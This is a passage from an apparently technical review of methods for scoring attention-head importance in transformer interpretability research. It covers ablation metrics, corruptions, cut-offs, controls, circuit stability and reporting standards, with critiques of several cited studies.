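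Another shortcut is to ignore interactions between more than two heads. For B and C, the totals split into 3 for B, 2 for C and an interaction of $3 - 3 - 2 = -2$. Each head gets its own term plus half the interaction, which gives 2 and 1 again. Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, applies this idea within each layer:

$$\varphi_i \approx \Delta_i + \tfrac12\sum_{j\ne i}\Delta_{ij},$$

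where $\Delta_i$ is a head's own term and $\Delta_{ij}$ an interaction. A layer of twelve heads has 4,096 subsets, but only 66 pairs.

Bouchaffra, however, defines the value of a set of heads as the joint entropy of the positions they attend to most. This measures how unpredictable those positions are across prompts, not how the heads affect the model's output. A head that attends to varied positions can score high even if what it writes has no effect on the output. The sign of the interaction term is also inconsistent with the paper's general definition. Two heads that attend to the same positions have less joint entropy than the sum of their separate entropies, so their interaction should be negative, as it is for B and C. Bouchaffra enters it as positive, which raises the scores of heads that duplicate one another.

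Leaving out groups larger than pairs is also doubtful, because the one three-head interaction the paper reports for GPT-2's first layer, −5.4, is about as large in magnitude as the pair terms, which range from 5.4 to 6.2. The scores still had some practical use. Pruning the lowest-scoring 20% of GPT-2's heads raised perplexity on mathematics problems from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 for random pruning. When Bouchaffra pruned 12% or less, random pruning was sometimes better.

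### Learned gates

Instead of averaging over sets of heads, an analyst can use gradient descent to look for one good set. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, multiply the output of each head by a gate $g_h$ between 0 and 1 and train the gates together with a penalty on the number of open ones. Counting open gates gives no usable gradient, so they make each gate random during training and penalise the probability that it is not zero:

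$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}} + \lambda\sum_h P(g_h \ne 0).$$

A larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. After training, almost every gate is either fully open or fully closed.

Pruning 38 of the 48 encoder heads in an English–Russian translation model lowered its BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points. On film subtitles, four heads were enough to keep the score within 0.25 points of the full model's. Heads with recognisable roles, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its subject, tended to be the last pruned.

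They fine-tuned the encoder's other weights along with the gates, so the remaining heads could learn to do what the pruned heads had done. The experiment therefore shows that a translation model can work with ten encoder heads, but not that the original model relied on only those ten.

*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) trains only the gates and keeps the model's weights fixed, so the results describe the original model. A gate may stay open because the model needs the head or only because closing the gate makes no difference. To separate these cases, the paper fits the gates twice from the same starting point, once with a slight pressure to open them ($G^+$) and once with a slight pressure to close them ($G^-$).

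| Role of the head | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | $G^-$ |
| Interfering | Low | Low | $1-G^+$ |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | $G^+(1-G^-)$ |

When the fits were repeated with ten random seeds on four Llama 3 models of one to eight billion parameters, the heads' roles changed considerably from one seed to another. Across all the tasks, 84% of heads scored at least 0.5 for facilitating or interfering in at least one run, but far fewer did so in every run. In the largest model, the shares of facilitating heads were as follows:

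| Task | Facilitating in every run | Facilitating in at least one run |
|---|---:|---:|
| Syntax | 1.4% | 68.5% |
| Common sense | 18.7% | 60.3% |
| Mathematics | 25.3% | 75.0% |

Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sets of heads that are each sufficient for a task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. OR gates would produce this result. If either of two heads is sufficient, the pressure to close the heads' gates removes one of them at random. Some of the variation between runs may instead come from gate training, which does not necessarily find an equally good solution each time.

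One run of a gating method identifies a set of heads that works, but a head outside that set may belong to another set that also works. When Nam and colleagues compared their scores with denoising results from earlier studies, they gave each head its highest facilitation score over ten or twenty runs. The heads that denoising had identified scored significantly higher than the rest.

### Sets with built-in redundancy

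Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, make redundancy part of the definition. They look for a minimal set of heads $H$ such that any $K$ of them, added back to the rest of the model, restore a given share $\epsilon$ of the performance. With $\mathcal{S}$ for performance and $B$ for a baseline model without the candidate heads, the condition is

$$\mathcal{S}\big((M\setminus H)\cup H'\big) \ge \mathcal{S}(B) + \epsilon\,\big(\mathcal{S}(M)-\mathcal{S}(B)\big) \quad\text{for every } H'\subseteq H \text{ with } |H'| = K.$$

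This condition is too weak by itself. Any set of exactly $K$ heads satisfies it, even if the heads are irrelevant, because adding all of them back gives the intact model. Chowdhary and colleagues also list a further property, that the model performs poorly without $H$, and this is needed to exclude irrelevant heads. Together, the two requirements describe a group of heads that is necessary as a whole but whose members are largely interchangeable.

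An exact search would again have to examine every subset, so they first find the layers whose removal does the most damage, then test random subsets of the heads in those layers. In their experiments on a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, $K$ is 10 and $\epsilon$ is 0.25. They measure performance as the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the model's final internal state. If performance is 0.6 without the candidates and 0.9 in the intact model, a subset counts as sufficient once it reaches 0.675. A "sufficient" set therefore preserves information that the classifier can use, but the model may still give the wrong answer.

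### Whether one number is enough

When heads interact, different mechanisms can give the same score. The table compares B and C with two other possible pairs. For all three pairs, the total is 0 with neither head and 3 with both, and the Shapley values are 2 for B and 1 for C.

| Relationship between B and C | Loss from removing B; C | Gain from restoring B; C alone | Shapley value of B; C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
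| C replaces B | 1; 0 | 3; 2 | 2; 1 |
| Their contributions add up | 2; 1 | 2; 1 | 2; 1 |
| They work mainly together | 3; 2 | 1; 0 | 2; 1 |

Shapley values alone do not show whether deleting B would lower performance by 1 or 3. Ablation effects alone would show this, but not that C can replace B. Reporting the effects of both removing and restoring each head distinguishes the three cases. For two heads, the gain from restoring a head minus the loss from removing it is the same for both heads and equals the negative of their interaction strength. For larger groups, this difference combines many interactions, which can cancel, so an equal gain and loss do not guarantee that contributions are additive.

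A single number is enough to measure a head's importance when the question specifies the state of the other heads, as when someone wants to delete one head from an otherwise intact model. A claim that a head is important to how the model performs a task doesn't specify that state. For a pair like B and C, describing what the heads do then requires at least three numbers, one for each head alone and one for the two together.

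## Metrics, prompts and controls

Analysts score a head by how much an output metric falls when they remove the head or rises when they restore it, averaged over a set of prompts. A different metric or different prompts can change which heads score highest, even if the intervention stays the same. A score also means little without a comparison to the effect of removing other heads.

### Six output metrics

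In the table, $y$ is the correct token and $y'$ is a chosen incorrect token. The intact model gives probabilities $p$, and the model after the intervention gives probabilities $q$.

| Metric | Definition | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | $z[y]$ | A head that only lowers competing tokens |
| Logit difference | $z[y]-z[y']$ | A head that moves both logits equally, or affects only other tokens |
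| Log-probability | $\log p(y)$ | Which competitor gained or lost; most changes when $p(y)$ is near 1 |
| Probability | $p(y)$ | Most changes when $p(y)$ is near 0 or 1 |
| Accuracy | Share of prompts on which $y$ ranks first | Any change that leaves the top token in place |
| KL divergence | $\sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$ | Whether the change helped or hurt the correct answer |

An invented example shows how far these can disagree. Suppose only "Mary", "John" and "the" have any real chance of coming next, with logits of 5, 1 and 3. Head E, from the earlier example, adds 1 to the logit of every name. Head F lowers the logit of "John" by 3 and does nothing else. Removing E gives logits of 4, 0 and 3, and removing F gives 5, 4 and 3.

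| Metric | Intact model | Loss from removing E | Loss from removing F |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Logit of "Mary" | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Logit difference, "Mary" minus "John" | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Log-probability of "Mary" | −0.143 | 0.184 | 0.265 |
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.867 | 0.145 | 0.202 |
| Accuracy on this prompt | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| KL divergence (increase) | 0 | 0.066 | 0.217 |

The logit of "Mary" alone implies that E matters and F does not. The logit difference implies the opposite. Accuracy gives both heads a score of zero, because "Mary" keeps the highest logit when either is removed. If the intact logit of "John" had been 2.5, removing F would have raised it to 5.5, and the model would have answered incorrectly.

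Probability and log-probability agree here on which head matters more, but they weight prompts differently. If the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.02 to 0.01, it changes by only 0.01, while the log-probability changes by 0.69. The average log-probability over many prompts can therefore depend heavily on those where the model was already unlikely to answer correctly.

### Metrics and corrupted prompts

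In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared these choices on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. They restored one head at a time in a corrupted run (denoising) and averaged each head's effect over 500 prompts. They called a head detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads.

One way to corrupt a prompt is to replace the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the correct answer. With this corruption, patching detected both negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, when the metric was logit difference, but missed 11.10 when the metric was probability. The original answer has an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so restoring a harmful head can lower that average by at most 0.03. Head 11.10 scored −0.022 and missed the cut-off of −0.027, which a head could reach only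 by removing nine tenths of the remaining probability.

The problem gets worse as the corruption gets stronger. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with three unrelated ones, the original answer's probability fell to 0.0005. Neither negative name mover could then be detected using probability, but both could still be detected using the logit difference. They recommend the logit difference for this reason, and because it is unaffected by heads like E that promote every name. They also consider KL divergence reasonable for circuit discovery.

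The way an analyst corrupts the prompt also affects which heads are detected. Zhang and Nanda also tried adding random noise to the embedding of the repeated name, a method from earlier work on factual recall. With probability as the metric, swapping the name detected one of the three name movers, three of the four S-inhibition heads and neither of the two duplicate-token heads, which attend from a repeated name to its earlier occurrence. Adding noise detected none of the name movers, two of the S-inhibition heads and one of the duplicate-token heads.

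Under noise, head 0.10 appeared to harm the answer, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps by signalling the repeated name. Zhang and Nanda found that its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared. On clean prompts, the name movers give 0.58 of their attention to the indirect object, but under noise they give 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other.

Restoring the S-inhibition heads' values recovered the whole logit difference after a name swap (1.04, where 1 is full recovery), but only about half of it after noise was added (0.49). Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states it never encountered in training, so parts of the circuit stop working normally. They call this evidence tentative.

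Even with the same kind of corruption, which token is corrupted affects which heads an analyst finds. When the second mention of the subject was corrupted, patching missed most of the three name movers. When the two names in the opening clause were corrupted instead, almost every combination of metric and method found all three. Zhang and Nanda's explanation is that each corruption removes different information, so patching picks out the heads that process it.

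### Averages over prompts and positions

A mean can hide a head that matters on only a few prompts. A head that adds 1.5 to the logit difference on one of the fifteen IOI templates and nothing on the others has a mean effect of 0.1, the same as a head that adds 0.1 on every template. Averaging absolute values, as Michel and colleagues do, stops opposite effects on different prompts from cancelling, but it would not separate these two heads, so the analyst needs the scores for each template.

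Effects can also cancel across token positions. If a head's output at "Mary" raises the metric by 1 and its output at the second "John" lowers it by 1, patching the head at every position at once may show no effect. Patching each position separately would reveal both effects, but it takes more runs and requires prompts whose tokens line up.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, give evidence that a model can use different parts for different prompt templates. They studied subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the model chooses between a singular and a plural verb, and identified a circuit separately for each of 1,000 prompts. The circuits fell into two groups, corresponding to two groups of templates, and shared many edges within a group but almost none across groups. Averaging over all the prompts could therefore produce a circuit that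 describes neither group well.

Dividing each prompt's result by the size of the behaviour on that prompt creates another problem. Wu and colleagues measure the unfaithfulness of a circuit as

$$U = \left|1-\frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}\right|,$$

where $Q$ is the change in the metric between the corrupted and the clean prompt. Suppose $Q$ is 0.8 in the model and 0.6 in the circuit. The gap is 0.2 and $U$ is 0.25. If $Q$ is 0.01 in the model and 0.21 in the circuit, the gap is again 0.2, but $U$ is 20.

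Wu and colleagues found one prompt with a $U$ of about 20, although most prompts from the same template had low values. Across prompts, the worst scores tended to occur where the model's own behaviour was weakest. The gap before division tended to grow with the behaviour. Wu and colleagues conclude that extreme scores mostly come from dividing by a number near zero. A head's patching effect has the same problem if the analyst normalises it on each prompt before averaging. Dividing the average effect by the average behaviour avoids these extremes but gives more weight to prompts with strong behaviour.

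### Cut-offs that depend on other heads

If heads count as important when their effects are more than two standard deviations above the mean, each head's status depends on the effects of the others. Suppose a model has 144 heads, of which one has an effect of 3, five have effects of 0.3, and the rest have none. The cut-off is then 0.54, so only the largest head qualifies. If that head's effect were zero instead, the cut-off would fall to 0.12 and the five heads with effects of 0.3 would qualify, even though their effects had not changed.

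Keeping a fixed number of heads, such as the top five, has a different drawback, because it selects heads even if none of them matters. A fixed score threshold, such as a loss of 0.1 logits, avoids both problems, but it has to suit the metric and the task.

Li and Subramani keep components that recur across prompts, so they need another cut-off for how often a component must recur. When they used one of their scoring methods to select the top 10% of components on each prompt, components that recurred on at least 85% of a task's prompts made up 60.8% of the average prompt's circuit. Components that appeared on every prompt made up 38.5%.

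### A misplaced hook

Some errors occur before analysts choose a metric or cut-off. Analysts usually ablate a head with a hook, a function that the software runs on a layer's input or output. Huang audited an existing implementation for GPT-2 small and found that the hook was in the wrong place.

The attention layer's output $o$ is the sum of its heads' writes, $W_O^h\,r^h$, where $r^h$ is a head's 64-entry output before the projection. A true zero ablation sets $r^h$ to zero, which removes that head's write from the sum. The code that Huang audited instead set 64 of the 768 entries of $o$ to zero and left every $r^h$ unchanged. Each of those entries contains contributions from all twelve heads, so the code removed a small part of every head's write and left most of the target head's write in place.

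Huang measured the difference on a copying task. Each prompt lists four common words, then a full stop, then the first three words again, and the model should supply the fourth. Huang scored each head by the fall in the correct word's log-probability. Across the 144 heads, scores from the two hooks had a correlation of 0.057, and the two top fives shared no heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001, and the top fives again shared no heads.

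The analyst might not notice the error from the scores, because the faulty hook also changes the model's output and produces a ranking. Huang's code includes tests that catch the error. They check that the correct hook zeroes the chosen head's 64 entries before the projection and leaves all the others unchanged, and that removing the hook restores the original output. An analyst could also test that zeroing a head subtracts exactly that head's write from the layer's output.

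### Accuracy at the floor and near the ceiling

Huang also shows that a model can be highly accurate without being confident. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of 200 copying prompts right, but the average log-probability of the correct word was −0.83, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 0.44. The correct word almost always ranked first, but the other words together often had more probability. An ablation could therefore make the model much less confident without changing its answer. Accuracy would still fall if the loss were large enough for another word to rank first.

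At the other extreme, the model answered none of 200 simple addition problems correctly, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. Huang used addition as an off-target task, to check whether heads selected for copying also affect something else. Judged by accuracy, any set of heads would appear to leave addition unharmed and so to be specific to copying. However, the log-probability did fall under ablation.

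### Held-out prompts and matched heads

Choosing the five highest scores out of 144 favours heads whose effects the sample happens to overstate. To remove this bias, Huang ranked the heads on 100 copying prompts and measured the effects of the top five on another 100. Ablating one of these heads lowered the correct word's log-probability by an average of 0.412 nats (natural-log units; 95% confidence interval 0.353 to 0.474). A loss of 0.412 nats cuts a probability by about a third.

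Huang compared this average with two controls:

- The random control drew five heads from anywhere in the model, 1,000 times. Their average loss was 0.029 nats, and 90% of the draws fell between −0.033 and 0.113.
- The layer-matched control replaced each selected head with an unselected one from the same layer, also 1,000 times. The average loss was 0.051 nats, and 90% of the draws fell between 0.001 and 0.098.

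No draw from either control matched the average effect of the selected heads. The resulting $p$-value of 0.001 is the smallest that 1,000 draws can give, because Huang counts the observed result as one more draw. Both controls average the effects of removing heads one at a time, so they do not measure the effect of removing all five together.

Four of the five selected heads are in the first two layers (0.0, 0.7, 0.10 and 1.3), and the fifth, 11.0, is in the last. Early heads affect everything computed after them, so ablating any of them could do damage. The layer-matched control is useful because it shows that ablating most other heads in the same layers does far less damage than ablating the selected ones.

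It does not show that the selected heads carry out the copying, and Huang does not claim that they compute induction. The three heads in layer 0 can't be induction heads, which depend on heads in an earlier layer, but they might provide the input that later induction heads need. They might also write something that the model needs on any text. Huang used only zero ablation and did not test whether mean ablation would do the same damage.

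### Effects on other tasks

To test whether the effect was specific to copying, Huang subtracted the heads' average effect on addition from their average effect on held-out copying prompts. The difference was 0.139 nats, so removing the same heads also worsened addition by about 0.273 nats. Random sets of heads had an average difference of 0.011 nats, but 7.8% of them had a difference at least as large as that of the selected heads ($p = 0.078$). In a larger run with 500 prompts per task, which Huang had committed to reporting whatever the result, the difference fell to 0.056 nats and the $p$-value rose to 0.274.

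The selected heads in DistilGPT2 did pass this test, with a difference of 0.492 nats compared with 0.023 for random sets ($p = 0.001$). The evidence for specificity therefore depends on the model. Addition is also a poor comparison task for both models, since neither can do it. A fall in the log-probability of an answer that the model never gives may reflect general disruption, and it provides little evidence about whether the heads serve another skill that the model does have. A task that the model performs well, but not perfectly, would give a clearer comparison.

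Li and Subramani tested specificity with tasks that their models could do at better than chance. With $\Delta_A^B$ for the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after ablating the circuit for task $B$, and $n$ for the number of tasks, they define the specificity gap as

$$\Delta_A^A-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B\ne A}\Delta_A^B.$$

A large gap means a task depends more on its own circuit than on other tasks' circuits. Across six tasks and five models, the gap averaged only 0.7 percentage points for circuits found with EAP-IG, a method based on integrated gradients. Ablating another task's circuit therefore did nearly as much damage as ablating the task's own. The gap averaged 5.4 points for circuits found with RelP, which passes relevance scores rather than gradients backwards through the layers.

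For most tasks, ablating these circuits lowered accuracy more than ablating random sets with the same numbers of heads and MLP layers, so the circuits did contain components that the models needed. This control can show that a circuit matters, but not that it matters especially for one task, which requires a comparison with other tasks.

Much of the overlap comes from MLP layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components: 14 MLP layers and three heads. One head attends mostly to the token at the start of the text, and the other two attend to relevant words whatever the task. The near-zero gap is therefore weak evidence about heads alone.

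The addition circuit was the one clear exception to the lack of specificity. When Li and Subramani ablated only the components that the addition circuit did not share with its paired circuit, accuracy fell by 95% on addition and by an average of 25% on the other tasks. Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were also much more specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points under the two methods, but few of those neurons recurred from one prompt to the next.

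### Edges under different samples and settings

Most research on how much results depend on the analyst's choices concerns edges, not heads. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but tens of thousands of edges, so two circuits can include the same heads and still share few edges. Studies usually measure overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

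*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured how much edge effects vary between prompts. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect was often about half the mean. For a simple gradient estimate of the effect, it often exceeded the mean, so the approximation added noise to effects that already varied.

Méloux and colleagues repeated circuit discovery on 100 datasets, each made by drawing prompts from the original dataset with replacement. Across three tasks and three models, the circuits had an average overlap of 0.561. Paraphrasing the prompts gave a higher average, 0.799. Two differences between the studies could explain why Wu and colleagues instead found nearly separate circuits for different templates. Wu and colleagues report that split on subject–verb agreement, and Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase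 the prompts for that task. Méloux and colleagues also averaged scores over many prompts before choosing edges, which can hide differences between templates.

Méloux and colleagues report the lowest overlaps between circuits when they change the method. They ran seven versions of a gradient-based search on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and compared each circuit with the median one. The overlap was as low as 0.086 on a task about completing years and 0.071 on the IOI task.

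These figures come from very small circuits. On the IOI task, the circuits had nine and six edges, so an overlap of 0.071 means they shared one edge. Sharing one more would have raised the overlap to 0.154. On the other task, the circuits had 10 and 28 edges and shared three. Even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one, the overlap would have been only 0.357. The IOI circuits were also poor explanations of the model, since the outputs of both differed from the model's on 69% of prompts. The experiment shows that the search is unreliable at this size, but not that two good circuits for the task would have little in common.

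Faithfulness scores also depend on the analyst's choices. In *Transformer Circuit Evaluation Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) examined how researchers compute these scores. According to Mahale's summary in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), they found the scores highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes and concluded that a score reflects the researcher's methods as well as the circuit.

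Mahale's study varied seven choices at once, including the search method, the ablation, the metric and the threshold. All the settings came from published implementations, and Mahale registered the analysis plan before running the main experiment. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, 7,561 of 15,840 combinations of settings produced a circuit. Half of all pairs of these circuits had an overlap of 0.04 or less.

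Mahale also used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement about whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers, and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed. The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs of circuits. The most common statement (41.1%) placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) in late layers. Standardising the metric reduced disagreement more than standardising any of the other six choices, but the statements still differed in 59.4% of pairs.

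Much of this variation comes from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. A circuit with 10 edges and one with 10,000 cannot have an overlap above 0.001, and such pairs make up about 18% of the total. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the statements differed in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random circuits. The discovered circuits therefore carry some stable information about the model. Their advantage over random circuits comes from circuits of up to 200 edges. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, random circuits gave more consistent statements, because they involve nearly every component and so resemble one another.

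### Different edges, similar performance

Two circuits that share few edges may still do the same job. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They kept the task and the search method fixed, but built the prompts from words in different frequency ranges. This gave them 75 circuits, each of which outperformed all 100 random circuits of the same size.

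Repeated searches in the same frequency range found circuits that overlapped by 0.385 to 0.795, depending on the model. The overlap between circuits from different ranges was only 0.013 to 0.032 lower. Bayat Makou and colleagues also added the edges specific to one range to a core that all the circuits shared. This raised accuracy on the other ranges by 81% to 97% as much as on the range the edges came from, while adding random edges raised it only a little. The researchers conclude that each search finds one of many interchangeable circuits.

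Mahale reports the opposite. Pairs of circuits in that study were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, barely more than expected by chance given their accuracies. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

The studies differ in ways that may explain this. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the input words, while Mahale also changed the search method, ablation and metric. The studies also measured different things. Two circuits that each get 95% of prompts right would both do well in a transfer test, but if they fail on different prompts, their kappa could still be near zero. Similar accuracy therefore doesn't show that two circuits process each prompt in the same way.

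Some of the variation may come from the scoring method and may be reducible. Wu and colleagues changed EAP-IG to weight the gradient at each step in proportion to how far the activation moves. Circuits from resampled data then overlapped at least as much as before, and often more, with similar faithfulness.

### Stability of head-level results

Studies that keep only selected edges test a circuit more strictly than most head-level studies do. When an analyst keeps a head, all its outgoing edges usually stay active, including those an edge search would reject. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping all outgoing edges raised a circuit's measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A set of heads can therefore appear faithful even when the selected edges between them are not enough to perform the task.

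Some evidence suggests that head rankings vary less than sets of edges. Huang ranked all 144 heads on each half of the copying prompts, and the two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.974, although both halves used the same template and method. The standard copying mechanism links previous-token heads to induction heads, and in the Pythia circuits, 85% to 100% of its edges appeared in every frequency range. Many of the edges that varied came from heads that attend to the start token or spread their attention widely.

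Changing the scoring method has a larger effect. Component scores from Li and Subramani's two methods had an average rank correlation of only 0.36 on the same prompt. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Changing the method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did, although these circuits include MLP layers as well as heads.

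Zhang and Nanda's results on heads were more consistent in that every head they detected belonged to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found. However, changing the metric or the corruption changed which of the main IOI heads they detected, and using noise as the corruption gave head 0.10 the wrong sign.

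## How a paper should state its criterion

A paper that calls a head "important" could be making any of at least five claims, each with its own measure. Readers can check the paper more easily if it states the specific claim.

| Claim about a head | Measure | What the measure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| It writes the answer | Direct effect, with later components fixed | Whether the model needs the head |
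| The answer depends on it | Total effect of an ablation with a named replacement value | Whether the head writes the answer or supplies another component |
| It is enough to restore the answer | Gain from patching its clean output into a corrupted run | Whether the intact model needs the head |
| It matters given these other heads | Loss from ablating it along with named heads, or an average over many sets of heads, such as a Shapley value | Its effect when the other heads are in a different state |
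| It can be pruned | Rise in loss on broad data after removing all the chosen heads together | What the head contributes |

A head can fit one row but not another. In the five-head example, A fits the second row but not the first, because it acts only through B. C fits the fourth but not the second, because it matters only after B is removed. Pruning needs broad data because a head that does nothing on prompts about names may matter for other text. The value that replaces a head's output should also match the planned change to the model.

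Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, ask for a similar match in the language of causal inference. They want each paper to state its estimand (the exact quantity that would answer its question), the interventions it relies on, and the explanations its evidence can't tell apart. In one of their examples, researchers patch a set of components, find that the model's behaviour changes, and call the set "the mechanism". The word "the" implies that the set is unique, which the experiment did not test.

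Joshi and colleagues also class necessity as a stronger claim than an ablation can support, because it concerns what the model would have done on a particular input. But for a single head, the analyst can find this out by running the same prompt with and without the head, as long as the paper states the replacement value and what it held fixed. Finding out whether other heads could do the same job takes further experiments.

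### A model statement

Most of a criterion fits into three sentences. This example uses the IOI task and invented numbers:

> We measure a head's importance by replacing its output at the final position with its mean output over 1,000 prompts with unrelated names, in an otherwise intact model. Its score is the total effect on the logit difference (correct name minus repeated name), averaged with sign over 500 IOI prompts. We count a head as important if it scores at least 0.1. Five heads qualify, and on 500 new prompts they score 0.80 on average, compared with 0.05 for random unselected heads from the same layers.

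The first sentence gives the effect type, metric, unit, intervention, reference distribution and state of the other heads. The second gives the prompts, averaging and cut-off. The third gives the control.

The statement also shows that the ranking misses heads that act only at earlier positions, such as those that mark the second "John" as a repeat. Heads that lower the logit difference can't qualify either, because the scores keep their sign. Authors who want to include these heads could apply the cut-off to the absolute value of the average.

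### Main text and appendix

A detail belongs in the main text if changing it could change the claim. These details include the metric, type of prompt, unit, replacement value, effect type, averaging and cut-off, and they should appear next to the first ranking, along with the result of the control. An abstract has less room, but it can still say "ablating head 9.9 lowers the logit difference" instead of "head 9.9 is important".

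The appendix can hold the full prompt templates, the method for sampling reference prompts, the model checkpoint, the code and the test used to check that the hook removes only the chosen head. It should also list every head's score, including those below the cut-off, so that readers could apply a different cut-off without rerunning the experiment. For GPT-2 small, that is only 144 numbers.

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose a similar minimum. They say papers should report the intervention and its settings, thresholds, datasets and code in a structured format that lets an auditor recompute the statistics. Their ten-step audit of a patching study also reproduces some of the results and repeats the analysis with other metrics, corruptions, random seeds and prompts.

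An invented medical case illustrates the audit. A model reads short patient descriptions and labels possible heart attacks as urgent, and researchers score its components by the probability of the "urgent" label. The auditors recompute the scores using the logit difference between "urgent" and a non-urgent label. Several components that had looked important now have a negligible or negative effect, so the auditors reject the causal claim and ask for a new study with metrics chosen in advance.

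A paper needs to explain why its metric fits its claim. A component can make "urgent" more probable just by lowering the logits of unrelated tokens, which leaves the logit difference between "urgent" and the alternative answer unchanged. Probability is still the better metric for some claims. If a hospital's software raised an alarm whenever the probability of "urgent" passed 0.5, a study of those alarms should measure the probability.

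### Rewriting a claim about a jet tagger

Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied circuit analysis to a small transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles that high-energy collisions produce. The model decides whether a jet came from a top quark or from the background of light quarks and gluons (QCD). They studied the sixteen heads in its four particle attention layers. Their metric is

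$$\mathrm{LD} = \log p_{\text{top}} - \log p_{\text{QCD}}.$$

One study set each head's output to zero, measured the fall in average LD over 5,000 top jets, and averaged the results over models trained from five random seeds. Ablating L0H1 (layer 0, head 1) lowered LD by 1.491 ± 0.051, and ablating L1H3 lowered it by 1.469 ± 0.054 (mean ± standard deviation across seeds). The six heads with the highest scores became the candidate circuit.

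| Item | What the paper states | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Log-probability of "top" minus that of "QCD" | Whether a head helps to separate the two classes |
| Inputs | 5,000 simulated top jets | The effect on background jets |
| Unit and intervention | Whole head, set to zero | The ranking under any other replacement value |
| Effect type | Total effect, judging by the procedure | No explicit label |
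| Averaging | Mean over jets and five training runs | How heads in different runs correspond |
| Cut-off | Six highest scores | Why six, when twelve heads pass a two-standard-deviation test |
| Control | 200 random sets of six heads | Comparison with sets matched by layer |

The paper states most of its criterion and acknowledges that it does not test whether the circuit is minimal. Several of the points it leaves open could still change the conclusion.

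A head can appear important when its effect is measured only on top jets, even if it does nothing to tell them apart from background jets. For example, suppose a head adds 1 to the logit difference (LD) of every jet. Removing it would lower the average LD on top jets by 1. The analyst could correct for this by subtracting the head's effect on background jets from its effect on top jets.

The paper should also explain its averaging over seeds. Heads in the same layer are interchangeable before training, so L0H1 in one model need not correspond to L0H1 in another. Yet the same six labels rank highest in all five runs, and the reported standard deviations all lie between 0.050 and 0.056. This would be surprising for independently trained models unless something aligned the labels across them, such as a matching step or shared starting weights. The section that reports the scores mentions neither.

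The scores don't establish a single most important head, since L0H1 and L1H3 differ by less than half a standard deviation. The significance test is also ambiguous about sign. L2H0 fails it with a score of −0.113 ± 0.054, which is more than two standard deviations below zero, so the test apparently counts only positive scores.

For the control, Rai and Ganguly measured the AUC, the probability that the model scores a random top jet above a random background jet. With only the six selected heads active, the AUC was 0.953, compared with 0.979 for the full model. They describe this as 97.3% of full performance, but guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and measured from that baseline the six heads keep about 94% of the performance. Random sets of six heads averaged 0.869, or about 77% on the same scale, and eight of the 200 random sets did at least as well as the selected one. The selected set has two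 heads in layer 0, three in layer 1 and one in layer 3. Only 96 sets have this composition, so testing all of them would have taken fewer runs than the random control.

The paper also reports "direct effects", but these appear to measure restoration, because the procedure puts a head's clean output into a corrupted run and the paper doesn't mention holding later layers fixed. L0H1 scored 4.25, where 1 means full recovery. However, the corruption hardly changed the average logit difference, which was 0.021 on the clean run and 0.089 on the corrupted run. Because the score divides by this small change, 4.25 corresponds to a shift of only about 0.29, which takes the average well past its clean value to about −0.20. Both averages are probably close to zero because the jets include both classes, whose logit differences have opposite signs. The result therefore doesn't show that L0H1 is enough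 to restore the model's ability to recognise top jets.

Zeroing L0H1 and L0H2 together lowered LD by 0.732. The sums in the paper's table imply that zeroing L0H2 alone lowered it by 0.732 and L0H1 alone by about 1.51. In all four pairs of heads from the same layer, the joint drop equals the drop from ablating just one of the two. Rai and Ganguly interpret these results as redundancy, but the numbers would be the same if the code stored only one ablation per layer, so that the second replaced the first. Exact agreement in all four pairs makes a software error the more likely explanation, though the published figures can't confirm it. Checking whether both heads' outputs are zero during the joint run would settle the question. The six-head result needs the same check, because that test also zeroes several heads in one layer.

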